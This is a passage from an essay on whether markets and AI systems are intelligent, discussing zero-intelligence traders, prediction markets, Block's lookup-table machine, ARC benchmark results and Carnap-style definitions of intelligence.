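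When the price of tin rises, a jam maker switches to glass jars. Glass then becomes scarcer, so a brewery sells more of its beer in barrels. A company that makes solder has no good substitute for tin, so it keeps buying it at the higher price. The remaining tin therefore tends to go to the buyers willing to pay the most for it, although none of them has compared their needs with everyone else's.

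Hayek compared producers watching prices to an engineer watching the hands of a few dials. He claimed only that producers adjust in the right direction, not that they adjust perfectly, and noted that the system works less well when prices are rigid. For example, if a long contract fixed the price of the cannery's tins, its manager would have no reason to change anything. Hayek also thought that people had stumbled on the price system without designing or understanding it, so it raises a similar puzzle to the eye, which works well although nobody designed it.

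### Whether a price is an abstraction

The price of tin seems to be an abstraction. A flood, a strike and a new use for tin can all raise it, because each makes tin scarcer relative to demand. Hayek argued that even a single mind with all the facts would need numbers like prices, because it couldn't reconsider every possible use of every resource whenever something changed.

But a thermometer also gives the same reading for flu and for sunstroke, and nobody would say that it has formed an abstraction. Solving the card puzzle meant guessing that the number of black squares mattered and their positions didn't. A market price involves no such guess, because every change is summed up as a price, whether or not this leaves out something important. For example, before buying a machine that fills glass jars, the cannery manager would like to know whether the tin shortage will last a month or ten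 years, but she can't tell from today's price. A price for tin delivered next year would help her, but only because other people have tried to work out how long the shortage will last.

A price can serve as an abstraction for the people who use it, but this isn't evidence that the market can find new abstractions.

### Traders without intelligence

To find out what a market contributes without its traders' intelligence, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced human traders with programs that made random offers. The idea came from a university course on trading by computer. Sunder (2022) recalls in *The Importance of Structural Rationality* that the students had to write trading programs and wanted their teachers to enter one too. He and Gode wrote their strategy in a single line of code.

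The market was a double auction with six buyers and six sellers. Buyers could bid and sellers could name asking prices at any time. When a bid and an asking price met or crossed, a trade happened at whichever price came first, and the other offers lapsed. Each buyer had a private value for each unit, and each seller had a private cost. For example, a buyer who valued a unit at $120 and paid $90 would gain $30.

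Gode and Sunder compared business students with two kinds of program, called "zero-intelligence" traders. Both kinds picked prices at random between 1 and 200 and had no memory. The constrained kind was also barred from offering a price at which it would lose money. Gode and Sunder measured efficiency, the traders' total gains as a percentage of the largest possible total. *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) reviews the results.

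| Traders | Efficiency |
|---|---|
| Business students | About 99% |
| Random programs that could not make a loss | About 99% |
| Random programs that could make a loss | 90% or less |

Sunder says that he and Gode spent months looking for a mistake. They found many bugs, but none that changed the results.

A simpler auction shows how random bids can lead to a good result. Somebody is giving up a concert ticket that one fan values at £100 and each person in a large crowd values at £50. If she gives it to someone at random, it will almost certainly go to one of the crowd, which is 50% efficient. If she instead gives it to the highest bidder, and everybody bids a random amount up to their own value, somebody in the crowd will bid nearly £50. The fan wins only by bidding more than that, which happens half the time. On average, the winner values the ticket at £75.

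The rule that the highest bid wins has raised efficiency from 50% to 75%, although nobody thought about what to bid. This is also the lowest efficiency the rule would produce for any valuation by the crowd. If the crowd valued the ticket at £10, they would rarely win, and if they valued it at £90, little would be lost when they did. In both cases, the winner would value the ticket at £91 on average.

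Sunder gives the same minimum of 75% for auctions of this kind. For a simple double auction with random traders, the minimum is 50% if there is one round of offers and 81% if there are more. He concludes that the rules of a market contain a certain kind of intelligence. The rules do much of the optimising, but always preferring the highest bid is a fixed procedure, like the weasel program's rule of keeping the closest copy, and it can work very well without being intelligent.

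### What the random traders still know

Gode and Sunder treated the rule against making a loss as a form of market discipline, like requiring buyers to have enough money to pay. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that an auctioneer doesn't know how much something is worth to each buyer. If you value a ticket at £100 and arrive with £200, no ordinary market would stop you from bidding £150. To enforce the rule, the organisers would have to ask buyers what the goods are worth to them and take away any money above that amount. They conclude that the rule describes how traders behave, and that the successful programs were rational enough to refuse bad deals.

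This seems right. Refusing a bad deal takes little intelligence once you know what the goods are worth to you, and the experimenters gave the programs that information. In a real market, the cannery manager has to work out what tin is worth to her by thinking about her customers, her machines and the cost of jars. The experiment removed the traders' bargaining skill but kept the results of this kind of thinking.

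Prices in the experiment were also much less orderly than one would expect from the efficiency figures. Gjerstad and Shachat compared the standard deviation of prices within a trading period, which was 8.53 for the random programs, 1.70 for people, and 1.74 for programs that learned which offers others were likely to accept. Even simple learning can therefore make prices almost as steady as they are with people.

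Cliff and Bruten (1997) showed in *Zero is Not Enough* that when supply and demand are not symmetric, random traders' average price can be far from the theoretical equilibrium, the price at which supply equals demand. For example, if ten sellers each have a cost of £50 and five buyers each have a value of £100, the sellers should undercut one another until the price is close to £50. Random sellers don't undercut anyone on purpose, so the trades take place at various prices between £50 and £100, and the average is too high.

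Efficiency could still be 100% in this example, because every sale creates a gain of £50 whatever the price. But the prices would mislead somebody deciding whether to start making the product. Hayek's argument depends on prices being informative, so an efficient auction is not enough to support it.

Cliff and Bruten then designed programs that adjust their profit margins in response to other traders' offers, and their results were significantly closer to those of humans. Cliff and Bruten say these programs require only slightly more intelligence. Much of the original finding therefore still holds, in that traders can be very simple if the rules are good and someone has already worked out what the goods are worth.

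### How a market can learn

Gode and Sunder's market kept no record of the past except the offers currently open. Storing old offers instead of cancelling them after each trade gives a market a form of memory, though this is not yet learning. Ladley describes simulations by Bollerslev and Domowitz in which random traders' prices became steadier when the market stored offers this way.

Some markets can also learn, even if their traders don't. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, such as £1, if a certain event happens. A price of 60p suggests a 60% chance. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) studies traders who follow the Kelly criterion, a betting rule that makes a person's money grow as fast as possible in the long run. When the price is *m*, a trader who thinks the event has probability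 *p* stakes the following share of her money.

- If *p* is higher than *m*, she stakes (*p* − *m*)/(1 − *m*) on the event happening.
- If *p* is lower than *m*, she stakes (*m* − *p*)/*m* on it not happening.

The bets balance when the price is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their money. If *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on are their shares of all the money in the market, then

*m* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …

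If the event happens, each trader's share of the money changes from *w* to *wp*/*m*. This is the same as Bayes's rule, the formula for revising beliefs in light of evidence. The traders are like rival hypotheses, and each trader's share corresponds to the probability that her hypothesis is right.

Suppose Anna and Ben bet each morning on whether a train will be late. Anna always thinks the chance is 75%, and Ben always thinks it is 25%. They start with £50 each, so the price is 50p. Anna stakes half her money on the train being late, and Ben stakes half his on it being on time. If the train is late, Anna has £75 and Ben has £25. The next price is 0.75 × 75p + 0.25 × 25p, or 62.5p.

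| | Anna's money | Ben's money | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | £50.00 | £50.00 | 50p |
| After one late train | £75.00 | £25.00 | 62.5p |
| After two late trains | £90.00 | £10.00 | 70p |
| After three late trains | £96.43 | £3.57 | 73p |

Someone who began by thinking Anna and Ben equally likely to be right would follow the same path. Bayes's rule would give Anna's view a probability of 75% after one late train and 90% after two. Neither Anna nor Ben has changed their mind, so the market has learned only because money has moved from Ben to Anna.

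Beygelzimer and colleagues also prove that such a market can't do much worse than its best trader. If we add up how surprising each outcome was, in bits, given the market's prices, the total can exceed the best trader's by at most −log₂ *w*, where *w* is that trader's share of the money at the start. Anna started with half, so the market's total can't exceed hers by more than 1 bit, no matter how many mornings they bet or what the trains do.

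This is the best evidence that a market can have an ability its members lack, but it depends on assumptions about how they bet. Real people don't all follow the Kelly criterion, and many who do stake only a fraction of the recommended amount. In the simulations, staking a fraction made the price depend more on recent events and fluctuate more.

The market also can't produce a hypothesis that none of its traders holds. However often the train is late, the price will never rise above 75p, because nobody in the market thinks the chance is higher. If a new timetable makes the train late every day, the price will settle at Anna's guess, even though it is a poor one.

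### Whose intelligence it is

Someone impressed by the prediction market might call markets intelligent collectives. On this view, a market can be intelligent even though no individual knows how to distribute the world's tin, just as a person can play chess even though no nerve cell in their brain knows how.

On a more sceptical view, markets optimise, but any intelligence comes from their traders. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes a free competitive market as "a weighing machine, not a thinking machine". The market compares offers, but people have to think of them. For example, a company can use the market to hire a cleaning contractor, but the contractor still has to decide who will clean which floor and when. Similarly, the prediction market weighed guesses that Anna and Ben had made.

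One can also reject the question because a market has no goal of its own. The cannery manager wants cheap packaging and the mine owner wants a profit, but nobody is trying to get the tin to where it is hardest to replace. Economists chose efficiency as a measure of success, and it leaves out how the gains are shared. If the fan in the ticket auction had been too poor to offer more than £20, the ticket would almost certainly have gone to someone who cared about it less.

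This is a good reason not to say that markets want things, but it doesn't show that they don't optimise. A process can optimise without wanting anything, as long as some ordering of the outcomes helps us predict what it will do. In one of Sunder's classroom markets, economic theory predicted prices of $82 to $86 from the traders' values and costs, and the students' prices soon settled in the low eighties. With different values, the same rules would have led to a different price.

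However, without some ordering, we can't distinguish optimisation from mere change. In *The Free-Market Algorithm*, Jaraiz (2026) claims that the market is literally an optimisation algorithm and that it needs no prescribed objective. In his program, simulated traders combine goods into new ones and open firms to make whatever others demand, so their trading determines what counts as success. But in the version he describes, the traders prefer the most complex goods available, an ordering that the programmer chose.

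### A shock of a new kind

A shortage of tin is a familiar problem, so it doesn't test whether a market can cope with something new. Suppose a solar storm disables every navigation satellite for a year. Ships now need sextants, paper charts and people who can use them. The prices of old instruments rise, workshops start making new ones, and retired navigators go back to sea for high wages. All this could happen without a central plan or any change in the rules of trade.

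Supporters of the collective view can say that the market succeeded in a situation that neither it nor anybody who shaped its rules had prepared for, which sounds like transfer. But sextants became expensive only because shipowners realised that they needed them. If Gode and Sunder's programs had been trading sextants, they would have kept bidding up to what the sextants had been worth to collectors before the storm, because the programs' values came from outside and somebody would have had to change them. Jaraiz's forecasts of national output don't help here either, because the average error he reports, 0.42 percentage points, leaves out years of crisis.

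A brain wouldn't work either if its nerve cells stopped doing their job, so we should ask which parts of the solution the traders could have found on their own, rather than whether a market could manage without intelligent traders. A single shipowner can think of using a sextant, which no nerve cell can do. But trading also shares a few thousand sextants among all the world's ships while finding the brass and glass to make more, and no shipowner could work out how to do that.

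People therefore deserve credit for recognising what the new situation has in common with older ones, and the market for coordinating what they do about it. The coordination is impressive, but it works the same way whatever caused the shortage. This supports the view that markets get their ability to handle novelty from the people who take part in them. That is so whether or not a market has goals, since the sextants will reach the ships in either case.

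### When markets fail

In some laboratory markets, people trade an asset that pays a dividend each period and that the experimenter buys back at a fixed price at the end. The asset's value falls as fewer dividends remain, but its price often rises well above that value and then crashes. Ladley describes simulations by Duffy and Ünver that reproduced this pattern with nearly random traders, whose offers depended partly on an anchor. Bubbles can therefore arise with very little strategy, though human bubbles may also have other causes.

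Traders in such an experiment could work out the asset's value if they knew the dividends and the final price. A trader who has done so may still overpay because she expects to sell to someone else at a higher price. On the collective view, a bubble is just a mistake of the kind intelligent people also make, but this mistake can occur even when individual traders know the asset's value. So even if a market's intelligence comes from its traders, its prices may not reflect all of what they know.

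Pollution is a different kind of failure. Suppose the cannery saves money by dumping its waste into a river. The waste harms people downstream, but they have no part in the cannery's trades, so its prices don't reflect the harm. The rules of an auction include no check for this kind of harm. The market could be 99% efficient for the people who trade in it while making everyone else much worse off.

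Those who say that markets have no goals can easily explain why the river is polluted. The process ranks outcomes by what traders are willing to pay, and we wanted a different ranking. If the government taxes the waste, the same process will lead to a cleaner river, just as changing its stored goal redirects Flint's robot, but somebody has to notice the pollution and think of the tax first.

A market does learn a little itself, because money tends to move towards people who have made good decisions. Outside prediction markets, this learning is usually slow and crude. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* compares it to running a business where the only feedback is whether you go bankrupt. This feedback is a single bit of information about perhaps millions of decisions, and it doesn't show which ones were wrong. It can still correct managers whose clever plans don't work, but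 the market depends on its traders to understand what went wrong and think of something better. Such a market is therefore a powerful optimisation process with at most a little intelligence beyond that of its traders.

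## Whether search or memory alone can pass tests of novelty

A market copes with a new kind of shock because the people in it do, but a machine has no such people to rely on. If abstraction is what distinguishes intelligence, a machine that only remembers or only searches should fail tests of novelty. Whether it fails depends on how much it can store, how fast it can search, and how new the test is.

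### Block's conversation machine

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), extended the idea of a lookup table from games to conversation. He wanted to refute the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anybody says. This view improves on the Turing test, whose result depends on how gullible the judges are. Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary, for example, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk in private to a program he had written, which imitated a psychiatrist by spotting words such as "father" and returning a stock reply.

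Block's machine would fool any judge in an hour-long typed conversation by looking up its replies. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour, so a very large team could in principle list all those in which one side talks sense. The team might write that side as Block's Aunt Bertha would have spoken. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence. After each further reply from the judge, it repeats the process, matching the whole conversation so far.

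Block's machine would always have a sensible reply, but he says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it made a clever pun, one of the programmers must have thought of it. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. He also argues that a table of responses could control a robot, because the senses can distinguish only a finite number of scenes and sounds, so a finite table could cover everything that might happen to the robot in a given time. If this is right, no test of behaviour can logically rule out a table, however new its questions seem to the judge.

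One objection to Block's argument is that it implies the intelligence of any machine belongs to its programmers. Block replies that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, just as our intelligence is ours even though our parents helped to produce it.

Another objection is that Block has just changed the meaning of "intelligent" to include what happens inside. He answers with the example of Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once, playing White against one and Black against the other. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves against the other, so they are really playing each other. People who saw only the moves would think Jones was a genius, but would change their minds when they learned his method. The ordinary meaning of "intelligent" therefore already allows that performance can mislead us.

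Block's example is convincing, though Legg and Hutter would still count a lookup table as intelligent if it did well enough. Block accepts that Martians with very different brains could be intelligent, and he rules out only machines that replay other people's answers. He admits he can't say exactly what his machine lacks, but suggests it may have something to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem-solving.

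### Why nobody could build it

Block estimated the size of the list. If there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words, and an hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences, there are 10^1500 possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. That is a good reply when the target is a definition, but someone testing a real machine wants to know whether that machine might be using a table.

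The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, calculates how long a conversation a table could survive. English carries about five bits of information per word, because much of each sentence is predictable. At 200 words a minute, that is about 17 bits per second. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible conversations, so the table must double in size too. Turning this round gives

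longest conversation in seconds ≈ log₂(bits of storage)/17.

In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber takes 10^120 bits as an upper estimate of what the universe can store, and rounds it up to 10^200 to be safe. The base-2 logarithm of that number is about 670, which limits a memorizing machine to only 40 seconds of conversation. The paper's calculations for tables of different sizes give similar results. The densest storage he considers puts one bit in every Planck volume, an extremely small unit of space.

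| What holds the table | Longest conversation |
|---|---|
| The whole universe, at one bit per Planck volume | 37 seconds |
| A ball the size of the Earth, at the same density | 25 seconds |
| A ball one mile in radius, at the same density | 23 seconds |
| A ball one mile in radius, at a trillion bits per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

The judge can't try every conversation either, so Shieber relies on sampling. If a machine replies sensibly in at least three-quarters of 1,000 randomly chosen conversations, the probability that it could handle fewer than half of all possible conversations is less than 1 in 10^27. Testing can therefore give overwhelming evidence that a machine has a general capacity, which no physically possible table has.

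But real judges tend to ask about predictable subjects, such as the weather or childhood, so a much smaller table could cover the most likely questions. Block suggests combining a fairly small set of stored conversations with tricks like Weizenbaum's. To catch such a machine, a judge has to ask something its makers did not expect, which is the practical reason for testing novelty.

Shieber concedes to Block that passing the Turing test doesn't logically prove intelligence, and he adds the condition that the machine's storage must not grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Both therefore think it matters how a system produces its replies. They disagree about whether its behaviour can reveal this, and Shieber has the better case for any machine that somebody could build.

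Compact storage may not be enough for intelligence. Block imagines a computer that predicts your replies by calculating the movements of every particle in your body. It keeps solving the same equations, so it doesn't need a rapidly growing list, but he thinks it would be doing physics rather than having your thoughts. This example is less convincing than the table because the computer works out each reply after it receives the question, and many people would say that a sufficiently detailed simulation of your thinking is thinking.

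Requiring a program to be compact also doesn't exclude search, because search mainly uses time rather than memory, and a few lines of code can try every option. A fast enough computer might easily pass a test that no lookup table could, as happened to some extent with ARC.

### How an ARC task works

Each task in Chollet's coloured-grid test has a few example pairs of grids, and a single rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule, apply it to a new grid, and get every cell right. As Pfister and Jud (2025) explain in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, the grids measure up to 30 by 30 cells and use ten colours, and the organisers keep some tasks secret so that neither the solver nor its programmers can prepare for them.

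Suppose each example starts with several coloured shapes and ends with only the largest one. You would guess that the rule is to keep the largest shape. This requires no special knowledge, but you do have to notice that size matters and position doesn't. If the largest shape were also red every time, you couldn't tell from the examples whether the rule depended on size or colour.

A computer can find the same rule without noticing anything. A programmer could write 100 operations, such as "mirror the grid" and "keep the largest shape", and have the computer try every sequence of them. The computer would discard any sequence that gets an example wrong and apply one that gets them all right to the new grid. There are 10,000 sequences of two operations and 100 million of four, but there are 10^16 of eight, which is too many for an ordinary computer to check.

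A program of this kind, relying on brute-force search, won the first public contest in 2020 by solving 21% of the secret tasks. Its success depended partly on its author choosing operations likely to be useful, so the program combined search with good priors. The result shows that about a fifth of the tasks did not require the solver to find a new abstraction, but the method failed on the rest. The best score rose to 30% in the contests of 2022 and 2023, and the winning entry in 2024 reached 53.5%.

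### o3 and the trying of many rules

In December 2024 the AI company OpenAI announced results for o3, a language model trained to work through problems at length before answering. It scored 87.5% on 100 tasks meant to be about as hard as the secret ones. Pfister and Jud give an estimated computing cost of $346,000. Contest entries had to run within strict computing limits, so their scores are not directly comparable with o3's.

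Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough but said the test was not an acid test for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with abilities about as broad as a person's. Pfister and Jud, who work at a research institute that ran earlier ARC contests, think o3 succeeded by trying huge numbers of combinations of known operations, which they don't consider intelligence. In their view, an agent is more intelligent if it can efficiently achieve more diverse goals in more diverse worlds with less knowledge, including existing skills.

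They point to two features that make ARC vulnerable. First, all the rules are combinations of a small stock of simple ideas, so the solver never has to decide how to represent the problem. In planning a journey, for example, somebody has to see that cost and travelling time matter before a computer can compare the routes. They say ARC tests only the second of these steps. Second, a solver can check a rule against the examples before committing itself, and wrong guesses use up only computing time. Most real problems don't allow this. An architect can't build a thousand bridges to see which stay up, although she can test a design in a model if somebody has worked out how to make one.

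This is a good criticism of the test, but it is harder to show that o3 solved the tasks this way, because OpenAI did not publish the details of its method. ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet helped to set up and that runs the tests, reported that o3 made 1,024 attempts at each task in the larger of two runs, which does sound like massive trial. But the smaller run, with six attempts per task and about 172 times less computing, still scored 75.7%, so most of o3's success did not depend on making a thousand attempts.

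o3 could also have considered and rejected many rules within each attempt. Suppose it considered a thousand in each of its 1,024 attempts, or about a million altogether. With the hypothetical stock of 100 operations, a million random tries would find a particular sequence of four operations in about one task in 100, and a particular sequence of eight in about one task in 10^10. A system that regularly found rules as long as eight operations would have to be very good at choosing which ones to try.

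So the number of trials matters less than how the system picks them, as with the chemist and her hundred compounds. But a system may pick well because it remembers what worked before. o3 had learned from an enormous amount of text, and we can't tell from its score how much its guesses relied on patterns it had seen before.

### Right answers by the wrong rule

ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize released in 2025, keeps the coloured grids but makes the rules harder to find by brute force. A task may combine several rules or use a rule that depends on something else in the grid. Scores reported by ARC Prize rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 92.5% in July 2026.

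The low starting score suggests that success on the first test was a poor predictor of how well models would handle more complicated rules in the same format. The later rise is harder to interpret, because better abstraction, more efficient search or more practice on similar puzzles could each explain it. Pfister and Jud's criticism still applies, because a solver can check its rules against the examples before it answers.

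Asking a solver what rule it used can reveal more than checking its answer. If the largest shape was red in every example and is also red in the new grid, a solver that keeps the red shape gets the same marks as one that keeps the largest. Their answers would differ only if the largest shape in the new grid were another colour. A correct grid is therefore weaker evidence of abstraction than it seems, unless the designers have removed every such coincidence.

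Melanie Mitchell and her colleagues took this approach in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025). They used ConceptARC, a set of simpler ARC-like tasks built around 16 basic concepts, such as being inside or outside something. The models, which included o3, had to produce the grid and state their rule in words. The researchers judged whether each rule captured the intended concept, and compared the models with people. They also varied whether a model received the grids as text or images, how much reasoning it did, and whether it could run code.

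With text, some models produced about as many correct grids as people did, but even the best models' rules often relied on superficial patterns and captured the intended idea much less often than people's rules. With images, the models produced far fewer correct grids, but in a substantial share of cases they stated the intended rule and then failed to apply it. Counting correct grids can therefore overrate a model's abstraction with text and underrate it with images.

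These findings support Pfister and Jud's suspicion, but they don't show that the models were only searching. Keeping the red shape is also an abstraction, because it ignores size and position, but it isn't the one the designers intended and will transfer to fewer new tasks. People use shortcuts too, though less often in this study. A model's stated rule may also differ from the process that produced its grid, so the rule is only indirect evidence of how the model works.

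### Tests that make each trial count

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, removes the examples. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the first two tests as passive and the third as interactive. The solver plays an unfamiliar game on a grid, with no instructions. It has to discover what its actions do and what counts as winning, and then win.

The score depends on how many actions the solver needs compared with people, so random wandering lowers it even if the solver eventually succeeds. The solver also has no finished examples for checking a rule in advance. This addresses part of Pfister and Jud's complaint. The scoring is also demanding for people. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%, although people can solve every game.

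The best AI score at the release was 0.50%. In September 2026, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one called the Provider Adapter. A harness is the software that passes information between the model and the game. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own method of preserving the model's earlier reasoning and condensing the record when it gets long.

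The difference is largest when the model does little reasoning before each move.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness. It also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because the two used different harnesses.

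OpenAI had found in July that Sol lost its private reasoning after every move, so it had to work out the game again, and that it also lost the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Correcting both problems raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an obvious interest in finding a fault in the test, but its explanation makes sense, because a person who forgot every thought after each move, apart from a few notes, would also play badly.

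Block's table contains answers that somebody prepared in advance, while the adapter preserves what the model has worked out during the game. Learning would be impossible without something like the adapter's memory. The gap between the harnesses therefore isn't evidence that Astra had memorised the games. ARC Prize still thinks that a future AGI should succeed with the standard harness, and it uses that harness to compare models from different companies.

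The adapter also preserves reasoning that ARC Prize can't read, so outsiders see least of how the model plays in the runs that score highest. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that independent researchers warn that Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimisation, meaning careful tuning of the instructions a model receives. But nothing in ARC Prize's description suggests that the adapter contains hints about particular games, and the score without it, 62.7%, is still far above 0.50%.

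### How Astra plays

Simple trial and error in the games can't explain Astra's results. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, it needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. It had expected the number of actions to keep distinguishing people from machines. It says that brute-force methods still waste actions, but that leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out how a game works.

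The notes that Astra kept in the standard harness suggest how it does this. Astra invented a compact notation for each game to record where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. One note gives the turn, the player's position, which way the player is facing, and that the player is carrying nothing. This is abstraction, because the note leaves out most of the picture and keeps what matters for the next move.

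Astra also searches. In a separate trial where it could write and run code, it made tools for each game. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program to find a way through, then added rules for combat and a model of the patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. The human testers had no such tools, so we can't use this trial to compare Astra with people. But Astra did decide how to represent the problem before searching for a solution, a step that Pfister and Jud thought ARC did not require. They may have been right about o3 and the first test, but not about later models.

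Practice is harder to rule out. Astra took few actions, which shows that it needed little experience within each game, but not how much relevant experience it already had. Anyone can play 25 of the games, and a company could make thousands of similar ones for training. Chollet's formula would count what a model had learned from such games as a prior, but the published scores don't show how much such practice Astra had.

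A system can also take few actions but use a lot of resources. The best run with the adapter cost almost $19,000. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus a bonus for each one they completed, and estimates that the electricity a brain would use costs less than a tenth of a cent per game. People would probably still score higher on measures that divide performance by computing or energy.

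### Whether enough optimisation produces abstraction

ARC Prize regards Astra's results as meaningful progress towards generalisation but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules, definite goals and no element of chance. A critic can go further and say that a machine's success shows only that the test was weak. That was partly true of the 2020 contest, as we know from how the winning program worked. But if critics call every test weak as soon as a machine passes it, no result could count as evidence of abstraction.

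To avoid this, critics have to say beforehand what would make a test weak. Pfister and Jud did this when they objected that a test used only a small set of operations and let answers be checked without penalty. ARC-AGI-3 penalises extra trials, but it still relies on the same few basic ideas about objects and space. Pfister and Jud propose a new test with a much wider variety of unknown tasks. A model that passed it without training on similar tasks would be hard to dismiss as merely searching.

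All these results are compatible with the optimisation view. Training a model consists largely of adjusting its connections to improve its performance, which is optimisation. If nobody wrote Astra's notation for it, its ability to invent notation came from training, much as the simulated insects acquired general patterns of development through selection. Enough optimisation over a wide enough range of tasks may produce abstraction, because a system with limited memory and time has no other way to do well at all of them. Shieber's calculation supports the same argument for conversation, since no table is large enough.

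This is probably right about where abstraction comes from, but it doesn't make abstraction and optimisation the same thing. Natural selection produced eyes, but seeing is a different process from natural selection. Mitchell's results also suggest that an optimisation process can stop at a shortcut if the shortcut gets as much reward as the general rule. Whether training has produced abstraction in a particular model is therefore a factual question that a high score doesn't settle.

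Researchers could get closer to an answer by changing the tasks after the model has learned them. If they recoloured everything in a game but kept its rules, a model that had learned the rules should need few extra actions, while one that had learned how to respond to red shapes would have to start again. If they instead kept the colours and changed one rule, a model that had learned the rules should revise only that part of its notes. These tests would help to distinguish abstraction from shortcuts in machines that can be built, although Block's imaginary table would still pass them because it would have entries for the altered games too.

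## Whether the disagreement is about facts or words

People who accepted the results of all such tests could still disagree about which systems are intelligent. Block agrees with Legg and Hutter about how his conversation machine would work and how well it would reply, but only Legg and Hutter would be willing to call it intelligent. No experiment could settle this, because they all expect the machine to behave the same way.

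Some definitions of intelligence are clearly bad, so people can't simply use the word as they like. Chen gives the example of defining intelligence as the time somebody takes to run 100 metres. Nobody would accept this definition, even though a stopwatch would measure that time exactly.

### Carnap's explication

In 1950, while trying to define probability, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap explained what makes a definition good. His method, explication, replaces a vague everyday concept, the "explicandum", with an exact one, the "explicatum" (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Carnap thought a replacement could be more or less satisfactory but not right or wrong, because the everyday concept is too vague to have one correct replacement. He proposed four criteria for judging how satisfactory a replacement is.

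- Similarity: we can use the new concept in most of the cases where we used the old one, though Carnap allowed considerable differences.
- Exactness: the rules for using the new concept are precise enough to connect it with other scientific concepts.
- Fruitfulness: the new concept helps us to state many general laws.
- Simplicity: the new concept is as simple as the other three criteria allow. This matters mainly when two concepts are otherwise about equally good.

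Carnap's example was the word "fish". People once counted whales and seals as fish because they live in the sea. Zoologists replaced this concept with a narrower one that excludes them, which Carnap called "Piscis". Knowing only that an animal lives in the sea doesn't tell you whether it has gills or lungs, or whether it suckles its young. Knowing that it belongs to Piscis tells you much more, which makes up for the departure from ordinary use. Gustafsson (2007) argues that explication even requires such departures, since it would be pointless to replace a defective concept with an identical one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* describes similarity as a way to keep the new concept relevant, and the other three criteria as ways to ensure that it is an improvement.

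Carnap thought that measurable concepts are usually more fruitful than those that only sort or compare things, but a number alone doesn't make a concept fruitful. He noted that psychologists had sometimes defined a quantity by an exact test, found no laws connecting it with anything else, and abandoned it. The flatworm's K of 21 could be abandoned too, unless it predicts something else, such as how well the worm copes with other poisons.

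To define intelligence, Wang adopted Carnap's criteria, asking for similarity to common usage, a sharp boundary, fruitful research and simplicity. A sharp boundary is more than Carnap required, since a concept can be exact without one. Temperature, for example, is exact but sets no sharp boundary between hot and cold. In the online book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang calls this kind of definition a "working definition" because it gives a specific meaning to a word that readers already know.

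Wang also points out that a definition influences the direction of research, so even a choice between words can have practical effects. For example, developers who equated intelligence with IQ would be tempted to train a machine separately for each part of the test.

### Chen's comparison of six definitions

Chen used Carnap's criteria to look for a definition that would allow a fair comparison between people and machines. He judged six candidate definitions in words rather than with numerical scores.

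| Intelligence as | Main point in favour | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on IQ tests | The tests are well established, and scores correlate with academic achievement | A machine can do well on the test and badly elsewhere |
| Solving complex problems | It is simple and close to how AI researchers measure progress | "Complex" means different things for different solvers |
| Maximising reward | It is simple and has been fruitful in AI | We can't fairly compare a person's rewards with a machine's |
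| Adapting to the environment | It comes closest to a consensus among experts | It is too broad and leaves out planning |
| Learning efficiently | It draws attention to how a system learns | Children often learn faster than adults, so intelligence would decline with age |
| Predicting accurately | It is easy to test and helps to explain how agents reach goals | A weather-forecasting system would be intelligent |

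One of Chen's objections, that the learning definition assumes unlimited data, is unfair because Chollet's formula measures how little data a system needs.

Chen thinks prediction is the most promising of the six and tries to repair it. He defines intelligence as "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction", and calls this the Extended Predictive Hypothesis. The requirement to benefit excludes the forecasting system, which gains nothing from its forecasts. It also distinguishes between two people who both expect rain when only one of them takes an umbrella. To compare a person with a laundry robot, Chen would put both in the same simulated world, ask them when to hang out the washing and when to bring it in, and check how wet the clothes ended up.

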